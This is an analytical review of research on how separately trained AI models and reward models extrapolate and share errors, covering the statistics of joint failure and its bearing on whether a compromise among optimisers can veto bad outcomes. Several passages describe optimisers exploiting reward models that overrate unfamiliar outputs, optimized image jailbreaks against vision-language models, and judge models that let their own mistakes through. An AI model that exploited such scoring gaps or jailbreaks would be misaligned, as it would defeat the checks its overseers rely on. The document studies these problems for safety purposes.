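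The study covered eight datasets and three loss functions, the formulas that measure error in training. Its shifted inputs included sketches of familiar objects, blurred faces and skin images from other countries. To measure unfamiliarity, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the shifted inputs from the training inputs and used its average confidence as the score, which ranges from 0.5, when the two are indistinguishable, to 1. They then measured how far each model's predictions were from the best constant prediction, and found that this distance generally fell as unfamiliarity rose. The evidence from text is more limited because it comes from one set of product reviews, and the researchers kept only reviews the model had misclassified to strengthen the shift.

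Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the size of the signals inside the networks. A trained layer responds strongly to a narrow range of patterns that its training inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs match those patterns less well, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. When the researchers calculated the output that the biases alone would produce from a late layer onwards, it closely matched the best constant prediction.

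There were two exceptions. One was a set of handwritten digits in which each pixel had been changed slightly in the direction that most increases a classifier's error. These adversarial images were less familiar than ordinary digits, yet the network's predictions for them were further from the constant and its internal signals were larger. The other was a model that estimated age from faces. Blurring the images moved its estimates towards the constant, but adding random speckles moved them away, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, a search for the face with the highest estimated age might well end at a speckled image, and other models trained on the same faces might also overestimate the age of speckled faces.

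Rocha and colleagues reconcile the drift with the straight lines by pointing to differences between the networks. A classifier's probabilities must add up to 1, so they can't rise forever, and normalisation limits the signals inside many networks. Unlimited growth is mainly an issue for networks that output an unrestricted number and have no normalisation. A reward model may or may not fit that description.

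A later experiment changed the account of which constant a model falls back to, tracing it to the unfamiliar training examples rather than the training set as a whole. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama 2 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. In one multiple-choice test, the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions were half B and half C, while those to familiar questions were evenly spread over A to D. On new questions that it could not answer, the model drifted towards B and C.

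Reward models behaved in the same way. Their predicted rewards for unfamiliar inputs drifted towards 1 when all the unfamiliar training examples were correct answers, which had a reward of 1, and towards 0 when all of them were wrong. Two reward models could therefore agree on familiar answers but score unfamiliar ones in opposite ways because a small part of their training data differed.

### What the patterns mean for an optimiser

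If a model's score keeps rising in one direction, an optimiser goes as far in that direction as it can. Once the score levels off, the optimiser's choice depends on how the plateau compares with the score of the best familiar outcome. If familiar outcomes score up to 0.95 and unfamiliar ones about 0.6, the optimiser is likely to stay in the familiar region. But if the model scores all unfamiliar outcomes near 1, the optimiser may choose any of them, including the worst.

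The Llama 2 study tested something close to this by training models to write biographies and plot summaries that scored well with one of two reward models. The first was trained on text by GPT-3.5, a different language model, and greatly overrated unfamiliar material. The second was trained on Llama 2's own attempts, in which unfamiliar material was mostly false and earned low rewards, and it did not overrate unfamiliar material.

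| Training method | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating reference texts only | 47% | 45% |
| Then raising the score of the reward model trained on GPT-3.5 text | 53% | 54% |
| Then raising the score of the reward model trained on Llama 2 text | 64% | 80% |

Even the flawed reward model produced better results than imitation, so optimising against it was not harmful on average. But the choice of default made a large difference. In these tasks, overrating unfamiliar cases did more harm than underrating them, as Kang and colleagues had expected.

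A shared plateau also makes agreement misleading. Suppose two systems both fall back to 0.6 on unfamiliar outcomes, and each can veto any outcome it scores below 0.5. Neither would veto a terrible but unfamiliar outcome. The systems would agree exactly, but neither score would carry any information about the outcome, and they would share the entire specification error, 0.6 − V(x). Rocha and colleagues suggest that a plausible, middling constant is in some ways more dangerous than a wildly rising prediction because people are less likely to suspect it. In one of their tests, groups of networks were confidently wrong about inputs far from the training data, even though the rule behind that data determined the correct values.

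### Newer evidence from transformers

Most of the basic results predate current frontier systems. Xu and colleagues proved theirs in 2020 for plain networks, and the 2023 study of constants used mainly image classifiers. Large language models are transformers, which combine ordinary network layers with attention, a mechanism that relates each part of the input to the others. Rocha and colleagues argue that transformers have the same limits as the ordinary layers inside them. Their argument is based on the structure of transformers and doesn't settle how a large language model's score behaves far from its training data.

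Small transformers can sometimes do better than smooth extrapolation from known cases would allow. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), two-layer models learned artificial rules, including one for updating a row of cells from their neighbours, and could apply them in cases absent from training. Not every seed succeeded, and for two of the eight input patterns under one rule, some runs settled on a different rule that was also consistent with the training data. Different seeds can therefore lead transformers to different general rules, much as they led the two-feature systems to different slopes. The tasks were synthetic, and according to the paper, its figures should not be applied to large language models.

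On other tasks, models seem to do something closer to local curve-fitting. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) found that transformers trained to write programs succeeded on new kinds of program mainly when the training data included a close relative. It hypothesizes that the models fit a local surface to their examples, and that this surface is very wrong far from them. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) reports that standard models given parameters outside the training range failed to continue the curvature of quadratic and cubic functions. They also systematically underpredicted the trend in functions that combine a trend with a wave. Separately trained models are likely to share errors that are consistently in one direction.

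A study of tabular models gives more direct evidence that staying accurate on familiar cases constrains a transformer's predictions less on shifted inputs than on familiar ones. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) adjusted the final part of each model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch of data while staying accurate on labelled familiar cases. These two goals conflicted when the new batch resembled the familiar data, and the measured conflict was smaller for shifted batches on nine of ten datasets. The paper's proof covers only extreme shifts, and the condition it requires did not hold on any of the ten datasets.

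### Agreement on shifted data

These studies mostly examine how individual models extrapolate, while other research compares many models at once. In 2021, Miller and colleagues reported a pattern called accuracy-on-the-line. Across many common tests, a classifier's accuracy on familiar data almost perfectly predicted its accuracy on shifted data when both were put on a scale that stretches percentages near 0 and 100.

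In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in how often two neural networks give the same label. They compared hundreds of independently trained networks of many architectures on more than 20 benchmarks. Wherever accuracy followed a line, agreement also followed one, with almost the same slope and intercept. On satellite images from new times and places, for example, the slopes were 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. Measuring agreement doesn't require the right labels, so researchers can use the pattern to estimate accuracy on unlabelled shifted data.

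Suppose two networks each label 90% of ordinary photographs correctly and agree on 90% of them. The lines fitted for small photographs with artificial snow predict that on the snowy photographs, each network's accuracy will fall to about 75% and their agreement to about 76%. Both networks must then be wrong on at least 13% of the snowy photographs, compared with about 6% if their errors were unrelated.

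The pattern has exceptions. On images of cancer tissue from different hospitals, models with the same accuracy on familiar images differed widely on the new ones, and neither accuracy nor agreement showed a clear linear relationship between the familiar and new images. The linear fit was also poor for wildlife photographs from new camera traps. For other kinds of classifier, such as random forests, accuracy and agreement did not follow matching lines, even where they did for neural networks.

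*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extended the work to foundation models, which developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. Many adapted systems start from the same pretrained model, so their errors might be too similar for the method to work. When the researchers varied one source of randomness at a time, only random starting weights in the final layer reliably produced matching lines. When the adapted copies differed only in the order or selection of their training examples, their agreement on shifted data stayed too high for their accuracy. In one test with altered photographs, the average relative error of the accuracy estimates rose from about 15% with random starting weights to 37% when only the order differed and 36% when only the selection differed.

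High agreement among systems built on one pretrained model is therefore poor evidence that they are right. Language models with different pretraining data did produce matching lines on question-answering and text-classification tasks. That makes their agreement a better guide to accuracy, but doesn't mean their errors are independent.

### Sampled inputs and selected outcomes

These benchmarks averaged over fixed collections of shifted inputs. None of them searched for high scores, as an optimiser does. Average scores may drift towards a constant while individual scores still scatter around it, and the highest of many scores can then be far above the average.

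The adversarial digits in Kang and colleagues' 2023 study show that selection can even reverse the pattern. An optimiser that searches for a high score is more like the algorithm that altered those digits than like blur or snow. The attack targeted a single network, so the digits don't show whether separately trained networks would overrate the same inputs.

Agreement on labels is also weak evidence that two classifiers give similar scores, and an optimiser responds to differences in scores. Two classifiers agree on a label whenever both rank it first, even if one is barely confident and the other is certain.

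## Why separately trained systems share errors

When a search alters an image imperceptibly to fool one neural network, the altered image often fools separately trained networks with different architectures and training samples. This is the clearest known case of separate systems sharing errors that a search can find.

### Features that many networks learn

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues traced these shared errors to the training data in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They call a feature useful if it correlates with the right label on average, and non-robust if a small, deliberate change to the picture can reverse that correlation. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not favor a cat's ears over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well. Because the texture is in the training data, other networks trained on that data will probably use it too.

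To test this, they altered each training picture slightly so that a trained network would assign it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. The labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained only on these pictures correctly labelled 63.3% of unaltered test pictures from ten classes, where guessing would give 10%. The invisible changes therefore carried information that predicts the label. In a related test of five architectures, those that learned most from such pictures were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial images.

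Ilyas and colleagues do not rule out other causes. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial images that did not transfer to other networks and found that networks could not learn a good classifier from those images. A search for adversarial images can therefore find errors specific to one network as well as shared ones.

Unintended features should mislead other optimisers too. But adversarial images stay very close to familiar ones, so they are good evidence about what a search finds near the training data and weaker evidence about what it finds at the extremes.

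### Weaknesses that did not transfer

Language models that read images gave nearly the opposite result. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 40 of them with images optimized to make a model give harmful help. Each image worked on the model it targeted but had little or no effect on the others, even those with the same vision or language component. The researchers made a serious effort to find transferable images and mostly failed, but they do not claim that none exist.

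When their search targeted eight models at once, it found an image that fooled all eight, in about as many steps as it needed for one. That image didn't fool models outside the group, and an image aimed at one model didn't fool the others. The eight-model result is less encouraging for the compromise argument, because a compromise among optimisers is also a search for something that every party accepts. The comparison is loose, since a search over pixels has enormous freedom and real outcomes may allow less. Still, it shows that a group whose members have different weaknesses won't necessarily reject every bad option.

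*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains why some attacks transfer and others do not. Suppose two networks give identical outputs for every input but encode those inputs differently internally. Any change to the input has the same effect on both networks, but a change made directly to the internal signals may not. If the second network's encoding is a random rotation of the first's, the effect on the second network averages zero, and its typical size is about √(2/(πH)) of the effect on the first, where H is the number of internal dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.2%.

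Researchers suggest that an image affects many of these language models more like a disturbance of their internal signals, whereas text is the input the models share. Text attacks built against two such models transferred to some of 14 others, with success rates from 0 to 100%.

On this account, optimisers that evaluate the same outcomes should share many errors because they share that input. But the proof assumes that the networks compute the same function everywhere. Networks trained on similar data produce similar outputs in the typical region, and whether they also do so outside it is disputed.

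### Gaps and biases in the training data

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models can have the same gaps in their training data. As in the two-feature example, a common gap produces shared error throughout the extreme region, but it doesn't determine where any particular optimiser will go.

Biased ratings can cause more shared error because they push every system in the same direction. Suppose answers of 200 and 400 words are equally good, but human raters give the longer one an extra point. Systems that learn this trend and continue it in a straight line will overrate a 10,000-word answer by 49 points relative to the 200-word one. Each will favour the longest answer available, and so will any compromise among them. Because length varied in training, different starting weights would make little difference to how the systems score it. Of the sources of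 shared error, rater bias seems the most likely to lead separate optimisers to the same extreme.

There is some evidence that models and people share such biases. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which language models acting as judges favoured long answers or answers in certain positions, and notes that human annotators sometimes do the same. The overlap doesn't show that the models learned these biases from people.

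### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares language models' mistakes using results from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace's (349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models on 14,042 questions). For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

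When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On HuggingFace, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choice. The random rate is lower there because most of the questions have ten options. Every pair of models on HuggingFace agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm.

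Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 job descriptions, 1,800 combinations in all. They rated 450 combinations by hand and measured how closely the models' departures from the human ratings correlated. A regression on each dataset then estimated how much provider, architecture and accuracy contributed:

| | HuggingFace: same wrong answer | Helm: same wrong answer | Résumés: correlation of errors |
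|---|---|---|---|
| Two models of average accuracy from different companies | 39.8% | 60.2% | 0.65 |
| Added if the company is the same | 6.6 points | 2.2 points | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Added if the architecture is the same | 7.6 points | not available | not available |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate | 5.0 points | 13.5 points | 0.09 |

On Helm, accuracy matters far more to agreement between models than provider does. On HuggingFace, sharing a company or architecture increases agreement somewhat more than a one-standard-deviation increase in accuracy does. Even so, average models from different companies already show most of this agreement, so buying from several providers would not remove it.

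### Common base models and copied outputs

Some of the closest matches have an obvious cause. A Meta model that reads images and a related text-only model gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 matched on 99.87% of theirs, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. We therefore can't assume that systems from different companies were developed independently.

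Systems adapted from one base model start with the same internal structure, so they should extrapolate alike until further training changes that structure. The image experiments suggest that some of this similarity can fade fairly quickly. Schaeffer and colleagues found an image that raised one model's score for harmful help to about 87.5%. After two more passes through the same training data, the image raised the score to only about 40%, compared with about 30% without any attack. Such images did partly transfer between models with identical starting weights and overlapping training data. Related models may therefore continue to share many ordinary mistakes while the weaknesses that a search finds become less alike.

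Developers also train models on labels and text that other models produce, which can pass errors on directly. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on the labels of smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. They then examined the test questions that the small model got wrong but the large model could answer correctly when trained on the true labels. After training on the small model's labels instead, the large model still answered 71.9% of these questions correctly, so it had learned some of the small model's errors but not most of them.

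A student learns its teacher's judgements only from the examples that the teacher labels. If those labels contain a consistent bias, such as favouring longer answers, the student may extend it far beyond the examples. The student can't learn the teacher's accidental errors on extreme cases this way, because the labels don't include them. Yang and Park's experiment fits this, since copying a good model's predictions on ordinary text did little to improve a poor model's accuracy on new combinations. If the teacher instead scores whatever the student tries, as a reward model does, the student can search for outputs that the teacher scores wrongly.

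A model acting as a judge can also let shared errors through, because it tends to mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges, and all of them gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the models' accuracy.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel and colleagues correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

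κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer when each draws from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is what that probability would be if the models were independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each right 60% of the time on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4²/3, or about 41%. If their observed agreement is 65%, κ is about 0.40. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum.

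Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, and the trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions. Similarity was only slightly higher on the harder questions than on the rest. They could not establish the cause of the trend.

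Their baseline assumes that wrong options are equally tempting, which is rarely true. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how likely two wrong models were to choose the same answer to each question. Pairs still agreed on wrong answers more often than this stricter baseline predicted. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the average excess was 0.167 for the 20% of pairs with the most similar patterns in their free-form writing and 0.086 for the 20% with the least similar. Dissimilar models therefore tended to share fewer mistakes, but still more than expected by chance.

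*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) provides the main counter-evidence. It examined 72 AI models on Helm and 451 on HuggingFace, using a statistical model that predicts each answer from a system's ability. When the statistical model also accounted for each question's difficulty, the excess correlation between the AI models shrank markedly or reversed. AI models may seem to resemble each other only because the same questions are hard for all of them.

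This is a good reason to doubt that particular pairs of models are especially similar, but it gives much less support to the compromise argument. If every system fails on the same question, none can correct the others, whether the failure comes from the question's difficulty or from a blind spot in the training data. The paper notes that the estimates depend on which models are in the sample. A mistake that all of them make can look like a sign that the question is difficult, so correcting for difficulty may remove the errors that S(x) represents.

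### Numerical errors and the noise in the answer

Numerical estimates show more directly how much error is shared between models and how much is specific to each. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models answered questions that call for rough estimates. Errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, and errors in answers from different models correlated at 0.59. If every answer's error has the same variance, about 59% of that variance is common to the models, about 31% is specific to each model, and the rest is random variation between answers.

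Errors from models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike than errors from other models. Part of the shared error follows a general trend with the size of the quantity. Mistakes in the answer key explain little of it, since removing the 5.5% of questions that an audit flagged changed the average error per question by only 5.3%.

Forecasting studies are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. It defines error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so all three models' errors on a question include the same chance outcome. If half the events happen, two forecasters whose probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2 and are unrelated to each other or to the events will still have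 errors that correlate at about 0.86. The high correlations in this paper are therefore weak evidence of a common flaw.

### Correlated trading in simulated markets

When agents trade in a market, their errors affect a price that all of them face. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, along with recent trends, volatility and analysts' views. They subtracted the part of each model's trading that responded to the price gap, then compared the remainder, which they call non-corrective, across all 21 pairs of models.

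More capable pairs had more strongly correlated non-corrective trading, whichever of two general measures of capability the researchers used. Having the same provider made no significant difference. The variance of the average of N such models is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²,

where σ² is the variance of one model's non-corrective trading and ρ is the average correlation between models. The first term shrinks as models are added, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues estimated the second term at 0.010 and the variance of a single model at 0.021, so ρ is about 0.48. Averaging seven models with that correlation would reduce the variance to about 0.012, whereas seven independent models would bring it down to 0.003.

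Non-corrective trading includes any common response to trends or analysts' views, and some of those responses may be sensible, so it is not the same as error. The sample is also small. It has only seven models, and each appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs provide less information than 21 independent observations would. Provider could still matter even though its effect was not significant in so small a sample.

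A second experiment produced shared errors without relying on similar training. Ross and colleagues filled a simulated market with varying proportions of copies of one language model and traders who placed random orders. When the commentary was neutral, the price stayed closer to the true value as the share of model traders increased. The researchers then gave every model trader eight pieces of commentary claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. In markets made up entirely of model traders, the average gap between price and true value grew to five to seven times the gap with random traders alone. The result was similar for all three models tested.

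Each market contained only one kind of model, so the experiment did not test whether a mixture would resist false information. But systems that rely on the same false reports can make the same mistake, even if they were trained differently. In the extreme region, an outcome in which sensors had been tampered with could mislead every optimiser that relied on them.

### Errors of fact and errors of value

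These numbers are nearly useless for estimating the size of shared errors about value, because most of them come from questions with right answers. A model that picks the wrong date in a history question lacks a fact, whereas an optimiser with the wrong values could know every fact and still prefer a terrible outcome. Multiple-choice questions also offer only a few wrong answers, so the 60% figure from Helm doesn't estimate how often two optimisers would choose the same extreme outcome from a vast number of possibilities.

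The objection is weaker against the causes of shared error. A system that learns values from human ratings is learning to predict those ratings, and the same data gaps, unintended features and base models can mislead it. Greater capability reduces the number of factual mistakes that systems can share, but it might make shared bias worse. If the ratings are biased, a better learner reproduces the bias more exactly, and so do other equally capable systems. No study described here measured this, though it follows if the ratings are the training target.

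The résumé ratings come closest to a judgement of value, and models' errors on them correlated at about 0.65 even when the models came from different companies. But Kim and colleagues calculated both models' errors by subtracting the same human rating from their scores. Human ratings are subjective, and any quirk in one appears in both errors and raises the correlation, much as luck does in the forecasting study.

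They also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used one of the models to choose the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants received no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. As the researchers acknowledge, some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable. The models' agreement on those applicants would then be correct rather than a shared error.

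## Why pairwise correlation misses joint failure

Most studies of shared errors compare models two at a time. Kim and colleagues counted how often a pair chose the same wrong answer. Tieman and Markou also accounted for how often both models were wrong at once. The compromise argument depends on the whole group, because a bad outcome gets past every veto only if every system overrates it. The nearest equivalent on a test is the joint-failure rate β, the share of cases on which every system in a group is wrong. A vote, or any other rule that returns one of the systems' answers, can't be right on more than 1 − β of the cases.

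In a group of three or more models, figures for pairs do not determine β, the rate at which all the models are wrong together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and write 1 for wrong and 0 for right, so that 100 means only the first model is wrong. In one group, the patterns 100, 010, 001 and 111 are equally likely. In another, the equally likely patterns are 000, 011, 101 and 110. In both groups, any two models are wrong together a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But all three models are wrong together in a quarter of cases in the first group and never in the second. Chen (2026) uses this example in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* to prove that no statistic calculated from pairs can identify β.

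The same thing happens with more realistic figures. If three models are each wrong on 20% of cases and each pair is wrong together on 10%, a correlation of 0.375, all three could fail together on anywhere from 0% to 10% of cases. At 10%, another 30% of cases have exactly one model wrong. At 0%, 30% of cases have exactly two models wrong. The group that never fails together has the lower β, but its majority is wrong on 30% of cases, compared with 10% for the other group. β alone therefore doesn't determine how a group will perform under every rule for combining answers.

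Models can often choose the same wrong answers yet rarely all fail on the same question. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so β was only 1.6%. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

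### Copulas and tail dependence

Scoring answers only as right or wrong is a coarse measure for optimisers, because the size of an error determines where a search ends up. For optimisers, it matters whether two systems' largest errors fall on the same outcomes.

Statisticians separate the size of each system's errors from how the systems' errors depend on each other. They replace each error with its percentile among that system's own errors, so 0.99 means larger than 99% of them. A copula is the joint distribution of these percentiles. Schmidt (2006), in *Coping with Copulas*, illustrates this with two dice, recording the smaller and the larger number thrown. Renumbering the faces 11 to 16 changes the numbers but not how the smaller one depends on the larger. Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that any joint distribution can be split this way into each variable's own distribution and a copula. Perrier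 (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, recommends fitting a distribution to the failures of each component in an AI workflow, then choosing a copula to connect them.

That choice has its largest effect at the extremes. Tail dependence is the probability that one quantity is extreme given that another is, in the limit of ever more extreme thresholds:

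λ = lim P(U₂ > u | U₁ > u) = lim [1 − 2u + C(u, u)] / (1 − u), as u approaches 1.

Here U₁ and U₂ are the two percentiles, and C(u, u) is the probability that neither exceeds u. If λ is 0.25, system 2 also badly overrates about a quarter of the outcomes that system 1 overrates most, and this share doesn't fall to zero however high the threshold is set.

The Gaussian copula describes the dependence between two jointly normal quantities, and its tail dependence is zero for every correlation ρ below 1. Suppose system 1's error is x standard deviations above its mean. System 2's error is then on average ρx standard deviations above its own mean, and its spread around that average, √(1 − ρ²), does not grow with x. For system 2's error to reach x as well, it has to exceed that average by x√((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)) times the spread. At ρ = 0.5, the probability of this is about 12% when x is 2, 1% when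 x is 4 and 0.03% when x is 6.

The t copula starts from the same two normal quantities but divides both by a single random number. Whenever that number comes close to zero, both quantities become large at once. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives its tail dependence as

λ = 2T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))),

where ν, the degrees of freedom, is smaller when the divisor comes close to zero more often, and T is the cumulative Student t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. At ρ = 0.5 and ν = 4 the value in the outer brackets is −1.29, T is about 0.127, and λ is about 0.25. As *Investigating Extreme Dependences* points out, λ is positive for every correlation above −1. With ν = 4 and no correlation at all, it is still about 0.08. Distance from the training data could act on AI systems much as the divisor does here. If every system's errors grow with distance, their largest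 errors will tend to coincide even when the directions of those errors are unrelated.

Two systems with zero tail dependence can still be dependent at every threshold that can be tested, as *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* points out for the Gaussian copula. Under that copula with ρ = 0.5, when system 1's error is in its top 1%, system 2's is in its own top 1% about 13% of the time, compared with 1% under independence. For the top 0.1%, the figure is about 5%, compared with 0.1%. *Tails of correlation mixtures of elliptical copulas* (2009) shows that with a t copula, too, this share can be much larger at a finite threshold than in the limit. The gap between the two shrinks in proportion to p^(2/ν), where p is the share of cases beyond the threshold, so at ν = 4, p has to fall to a quarter of its value to halve the gap.

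You can learn almost nothing about λ from a correlation calculated over all outcomes. Suppose two systems agree on which 0.1% of outcomes they overrate most and rank those outcomes identically, but their rankings of everything else are unrelated. Their rank correlation is 0.003, which most researchers would report as no relationship, yet λ is 1. Now suppose the systems still agree on which outcomes are in the top 0.1%, but their rankings within that group are unrelated and they rank everything else identically. The rank correlation is only a billionth below 1, but λ is 0. An optimiser that picks the outcome it overrates most is picking from that top 0.1%.

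These examples are artificial, but people have long made the mistake they illustrate. In *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999) warned that correlation is a natural measure of dependence for normal and closely related distributions, and that people go wrong when they assume its properties hold for other distributions. Riasat (2026), in *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails*, describes a similar problem in synthetic data. Two data sets can have the same distribution for each variable but very different probabilities of joint extremes if one has a Gaussian copula and the other a t copula. Riasat proposes a covariance-based test for other mismatches, but it does not cover this one.

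Estimating λ directly requires data from the tail. Among 1,000 outcomes, only ten lie in a system's top 1%, so an estimate of 25% would depend on two or three outcomes that are in both systems' top 1%. Frahm, Junker and Schmidt (2005), in *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*, compared the available estimators in simulations and described their pitfalls.

### A cause that affects every system

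Tail dependence describes pairs, but a large group can fail together for a simpler reason. In a common-shock model, every system fails on some cases, and on the rest each system errs independently. If the shock affects 3% of cases and the independent error rate is 17%, each system is wrong on 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.17, or about 19.5%, of cases. Two systems are wrong together on 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.17², or about 5.8%, and their errors correlate at about 0.13. Someone who saw only that correlation might well think the systems were nearly independent.

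For m systems, β = 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.17ᵐ. The second term vanishes quickly as systems join the group, and the first never changes. A Gaussian copula fitted to the same error rate and the same pairs gives a very different forecast:

| Number of systems | All wrong, if errors were independent | All wrong, Gaussian copula fitted to pairs | All wrong, common-shock model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
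| 5 | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 0.000008% | 0.05% | 3.0% |

With ten systems, the Gaussian forecast of joint failure is too low by a factor of about 60, although it is exactly right for pairs. Chen proves that in a model of this kind the factor grows without limit as more systems are added.

The Gaussian column depends on which correlation is used in the copula, a choice that also matters in real studies. The copula treats each system as having a hidden, continuous tendency to err, and counts an error when this tendency crosses a threshold. The hidden tendencies have to correlate more strongly than the right-or-wrong marks they produce. Here, a correlation of 0.13 between the marks corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24 between the tendencies, called the tetrachoric correlation. Using 0.13 in the copula would lower its forecast further and exaggerate the forecast's error.

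Chen attributes the growing gap to any positive tail dependence in one passage of the paper but rejects that explanation in a later one. A simulation supports the later passage. Chen used a Clayton copula, which has strong tail dependence between pairs (λ = 0.71) but no event that affects the whole group. For 53 models, its joint-failure rate was four times what the single-correlation Gaussian method predicted. With a common shock affecting 5% of cases, that ratio exceeded ten million. For a large group, then, the concern is the share of cases with a cause of error common to every member. In the compromise argument, that cause is the shared error S(x), which could come from a gap in all the systems' training data or from a false report they all rely on.

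### Sixty-seven models on the same problems

Chen looked for such a shock in 67 language models from 21 providers, from frontier systems of mid-2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to small open models. The main test was MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems without multiple-choice options. All 67 models answered 330 of the problems, and all gave wrong answers to the same 17, so β was 0.052.

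Chen then calculated the β that the pairs alone would imply. A Gaussian copula with one average tetrachoric correlation, 0.78, predicted 0.021, and one fitted to all the pairs separately predicted 0.023. These predictions correspond to seven or eight joint failures, but the models failed together 17 times. The single-correlation version would have needed a correlation of 0.89 to match the observed rate. A Clayton copula with the same average rate of pairwise failure predicted only 0.026, so the Gaussian copula's zero tail dependence does not fully explain the shortfall.

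Chen drew random groups of different sizes from the 67 models and compared the observed joint-failure rate with the single-correlation prediction. For two models, the ratio of observed to predicted failure was 1, as it must be when the prediction comes from pairs. As the common-shock model suggests, the ratio rose steadily with group size, to about 2.5 for the full set.

An earlier version of Chen's analysis made the mistake described above by using the correlation between right-or-wrong marks, 0.53. This predicted a β of 0.0016 and made the gap look 32-fold. The corrected gap is much smaller, which is a reason to be wary of any study that derives a joint-failure rate from ordinary correlations between marks.

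Chen ran several other tests:

| Test | Models | Questions | Every model wrong | β (95% interval) | Observed β ÷ single-correlation prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 17 | 0.052 (0.030–0.081) | 2.5 |
| MATH-Hard | 67 | 298 | 13 | 0.044 (0.023–0.073) | 8.3 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 0.079 (0.026–0.176) | 3.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0 (up to 0.03) | – |
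| GPQA-Diamond, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 | 0.127 (0.062–0.220) | – |

The ratio of 8.3 for MATH-Hard overstates the difference between the two mathematics tests. The models' errors correlated less strongly on MATH-Hard than on MATH-500, which lowered the prediction and raised the ratio. With MATH-500's correlation, the ratio for MATH-Hard would be 3.3.

The most informative comparison comes from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the models could choose among options, they never all missed the same question. When Chen removed the options and had a panel of five language models judge the written answers, all the tested models missed the same 10 of 79 questions. The average accuracy of the 11 models that took both versions fell from 66% to 51%.

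Guessing explains much of this. If 52 models each picked one of four options at random, the chance that all of them missed would be about one in three million. A β near zero on a multiple-choice test therefore shows only that at least one model picked the right option, possibly by chance. Free-response figures are a better guide to whether any model in the group understands the problem. However, the two GPQA results come from groups of different sizes, and 18 models will all fail together more often than 52 would, so the change of format may not account for the whole increase.

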